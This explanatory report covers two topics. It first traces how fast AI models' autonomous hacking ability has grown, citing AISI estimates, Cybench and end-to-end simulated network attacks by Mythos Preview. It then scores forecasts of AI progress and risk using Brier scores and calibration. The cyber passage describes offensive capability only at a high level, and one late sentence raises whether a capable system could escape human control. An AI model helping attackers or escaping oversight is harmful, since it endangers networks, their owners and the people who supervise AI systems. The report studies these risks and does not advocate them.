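AI hacking ability has grown faster than forecasters expected. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A tenfold increase takes about 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the February figure is for 80% reliability with a fixed limit on how much text a model could process. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

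Mythos Preview also came close to a perfect score on Cybench. It therefore reached SaferAI's hypothetical top level on one of the two benchmarks about four months after the December paper. Anyone who relied on Cybench alone would have concluded that the model had nearly every relevant skill.

Models score lower on tests of whole attacks. On a benchmark from the security company Irregular that requires a model to complete an attack from beginning to end, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 17%. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. These tests measure success on the whole chain of steps, so nobody has to guess how the steps combine, and the results should be much better indicators of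 risk than results on isolated puzzles.

AISI similarly found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model's gains on isolated challenges continued earlier progress, while its improvement on multi-step simulations was significant. A later version became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

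In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but was less sure about its ability to find them. After the model's release, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

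The jump in exploitation could be more worrying if earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Exploitation may then have been the weak step, and improving a weak step raises the completion rate most. In the five-step example, it raised the rate from 6.6% to 59%. But Mythos Preview's advantage in verifying flaws also helps defenders, because they waste less time on false alarms.

The predicted wave of attacks had not appeared by May, a month after the announcement, when Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many in the cybersecurity industry thought the alarm excessive. The absence of such a wave is evidence against the most dramatic warnings, but only weak evidence about what attackers could do with the model, because a month is a short time, victims often don't disclose attacks, and few attackers could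 have had access. In SaferAI's terms, P may have risen sharply while the number of attackers who could benefit stayed near zero.

Access is unlikely to stay so limited. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users. The date when attackers get such a model may therefore matter more to the water regulator than the date when a developer first builds one.

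SaferAI has identified one prediction that outsiders could check. A scenario in its December work implies that once models solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But at least one well-known group has been moving from these combined attacks to theft alone, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of combined attacks could therefore stay flat while AI-assisted crime grew, so a fair test would also have to count theft-only attacks and record which models the criminals could use.

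## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of harm from AI, but some forecasts of what AI would do within a year can now be checked. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked its readers eleven questions about the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but about half the actual figure for AI companies' revenue. On the three questions about risk that could be resolved, the readers' probabilities scored slightly worse than a coin toss.

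AI Digest ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in response to a debate over whether AI progress was stalling. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Respondents could skip questions.

The respondents were self-selected, and most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a similar milestone was 2047. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

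### The medians and the results

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
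| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a model can score above 1. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate than these medians on every question except the last. Some respondents thought that job losses and safety fears would make AI a major public concern within a year, but public opinion hardly changed.

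The two best forecasts in the table were partly lucky. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that other models of the time might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the overall median came within a point of the result because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. About a third of the respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Their median was about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

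Reported results can also change after forecasts are submitted. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast. The benchmark's designers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so the forecasts were for an earlier version of the test.

### Out-of-date starting points

Respondents underestimated progress most on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to network break-ins. A few dozen explained their answers. Some said the puzzles looked hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected developers to withhold good results because a high score on a hacking test would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 puzzles it attempted, according to Planned Obsolescence.

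The survey itself contributed to the error. Its organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had started from 45% and added the same 27 points, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

Revenue has a similar explanation. The question asked for annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total for the companies was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4-fold. Applied to the correct starting figure, that gives

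6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion,

still $8.6 billion short. The rest of the error came from the growth rate. Many respondents who gave reasons had extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure and only two to the full year, so this confusion probably played a small part.

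On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some respondents started from too high a score. They took o3's reported 72% as the baseline and expected a quick climb towards 90%. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, while the question counted only first attempts. The best first-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%.

This is rather encouraging for forecasters, because a survey's organisers can check this year's figures before asking for a prediction, even though nobody can look up next year's growth rate.

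### Scoring the risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk before safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It dropped one of the areas, persuasion, in April 2025, so the question about that area has no answer. Epoch AI counts the risk levels in the other three areas as having risen.

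The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Increase in OpenAI's risk level | Median probability | Squared error |
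|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.1225 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.2575 |

The average is slightly worse than 0.25, so on these questions the median respondent would have done better by shrugging. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a poor score with probabilities like these. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of predictions on Metaculus, makes this comparison for a much larger set of questions. The expected score for a single question is p × (1 − p), and for these three it averages 0.226. The gap between 0.226 and 0.2575 is tiny for such a small sample. If the events were independent, all three would happen with probability

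0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12,

or about one time in eight or nine.

The three answers were not independent, which weakens the evidence further because they are closer to one observation than to three. One strong new model could raise several risk levels at once, and the same company made all three decisions. If the causes overlapped perfectly, the chance of three increases could be as high as 30%.

Without the weapons question, the score is 0.14, comfortably better than guessing. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the framework it referred to. The later decision to count it as a yes changed the result from good to bad. That decision was a judgement call, but a defensible one, since GPT-5.2 appears to meet the old framework's description of high risk.

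Respondents gave a forecast of 30% because many of them reasonably doubted that a model could help an expert develop a truly new kind of weapon. Epoch AI agrees that no model had done this. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated this kind of help.

The risk level a company assigns to a model depends on the model's abilities, the tests the company runs, and how cautious the company is when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI, for example, tightened its biological precautions in 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would seriously help novices, which is a much lower bar than demonstrating that they would. A company can also rewrite the scale, as this survey's organisers discovered. A forecaster might therefore be right about a model's abilities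 and wrong about its risk level, or the reverse.

### Accurate medians and calibrated people

The median forecasts for the benchmarks don't show that the respondents were good forecasters. A median can be accurate even when many individual forecasts are wrong, provided the errors fall on both sides of the truth, as they did on FrontierMath. Checking a median's accuracy takes one forecast per person and one result. Calibration is a property of stated probabilities, so checking it for one person takes many questions on which that person said how sure they were.

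Respondents to the survey could add an 80% interval to each forecast, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they were calibrated, about 80% of the intervals should have contained the result. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, about 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the result.

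That is close to 80%, which suggests the group was not wildly overconfident. But the 906 intervals cover only seven results. When revenue grew almost fivefold, dozens of people's intervals missed at once, and asking another thousand people the same question would not have made the test any stronger. The people who gave intervals were also a minority, and probably more careful than the rest. On RE-Bench, for example, 380 people gave a forecast and 149 gave a valid interval.

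Seven questions provide almost no information about an individual respondent's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person would have a 21% chance of catching all seven results in their 80% intervals, and a 15% chance of catching four or fewer. By a standard calculation, it would take roughly 140 independent questions to distinguish someone whose intervals are right 80% of the time from someone whose intervals are right 70% of the time.

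Some forecasting platforms have data on that scale. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even these results apply only to crowds, and any individual forecaster could be badly calibrated.

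Even with a large sample, people can disagree about what a score means. Critics once called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no questions about AI close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus disputed this, saying its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. The expected score helps explain both the result and the reply. A calibrated forecaster who said 70% on every question would average 0.21, and those forecasts would still be useful.

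Ranking forecasters is hard for the same reason. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs in a Metaculus tournament. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calculates that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 93% of the time. Scores varied so much from question to question that the tournament could not show which team was better.

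### Other forecasts that have come due

AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores more accurately than most earlier groups, which usually underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues summarise forecasts of benchmark scores that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual score was far out in the tail of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

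The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed a similar pattern. Its superforecasters had also expected spending on training runs to grow slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
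| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but they too had given each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The same participants greatly overestimated progress in hydrogen production and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

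Across the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On average, members of neither group beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

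*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. Its respondents are closer than AI Digest's readers to the people a government would consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Most of the survey's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved, but early signs again point to underestimates.

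In late 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so a few problems can separate a good forecast from a very bad one. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the previous leading models had each solved a different one, for a total of three.

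The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date almost as quickly. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The survey had given the panel a starting value of 1.5 hours, another figure that was about to go out of date.

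AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, repeated their survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers topics including benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Entries closed in January, and the organisers cannot score them until the year ends. Cotra had to withdraw one of her 2026 forecasts, on task length, within weeks.

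### Near-term accuracy and views on catastrophe

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So far, then, there is little evidence that people who forecast next year's benchmarks well also agree about the chance of disaster. If they did, a regulator could simply listen to them.

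The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement about AI. Noisy measurements of skill also tend to hide real correlations. The forecasts of the biology trial concerned AI more directly, and the most accurate participants gave only a slightly lower risk of a major outbreak than the group as a whole. But Parry and colleagues found that the middle half of this accurate group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference, even though these participants had agreed about the laboratory trial.

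In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. The later group was slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be chance. This undercuts an inference that the AI Futures Project draws but warns is naive, that the world may be roughly on track for human-level machines in 2030 because the forecasters, whose median date was 2030, were about right on benchmarks. Those with later dates were about right too, and someone can predict benchmark scores accurately while believing that they have little to do with replacing human workers.

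Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, ranked 41st of 413 respondents, and eighth among the 138 who answered before o3 was announced. Cotra ranked third, although she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and forecast revenue of about $17 billion. These results show that both could anticipate a year of AI progress better than most of a well-informed group. But individual rankings, too, are weak evidence about whether a capable system would escape human control, because that depends on facts the survey did not cover.

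A better test is due in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has not, both groups will have excellent Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0081, with little meaningful difference between them. If he has, both will have been badly wrong, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.
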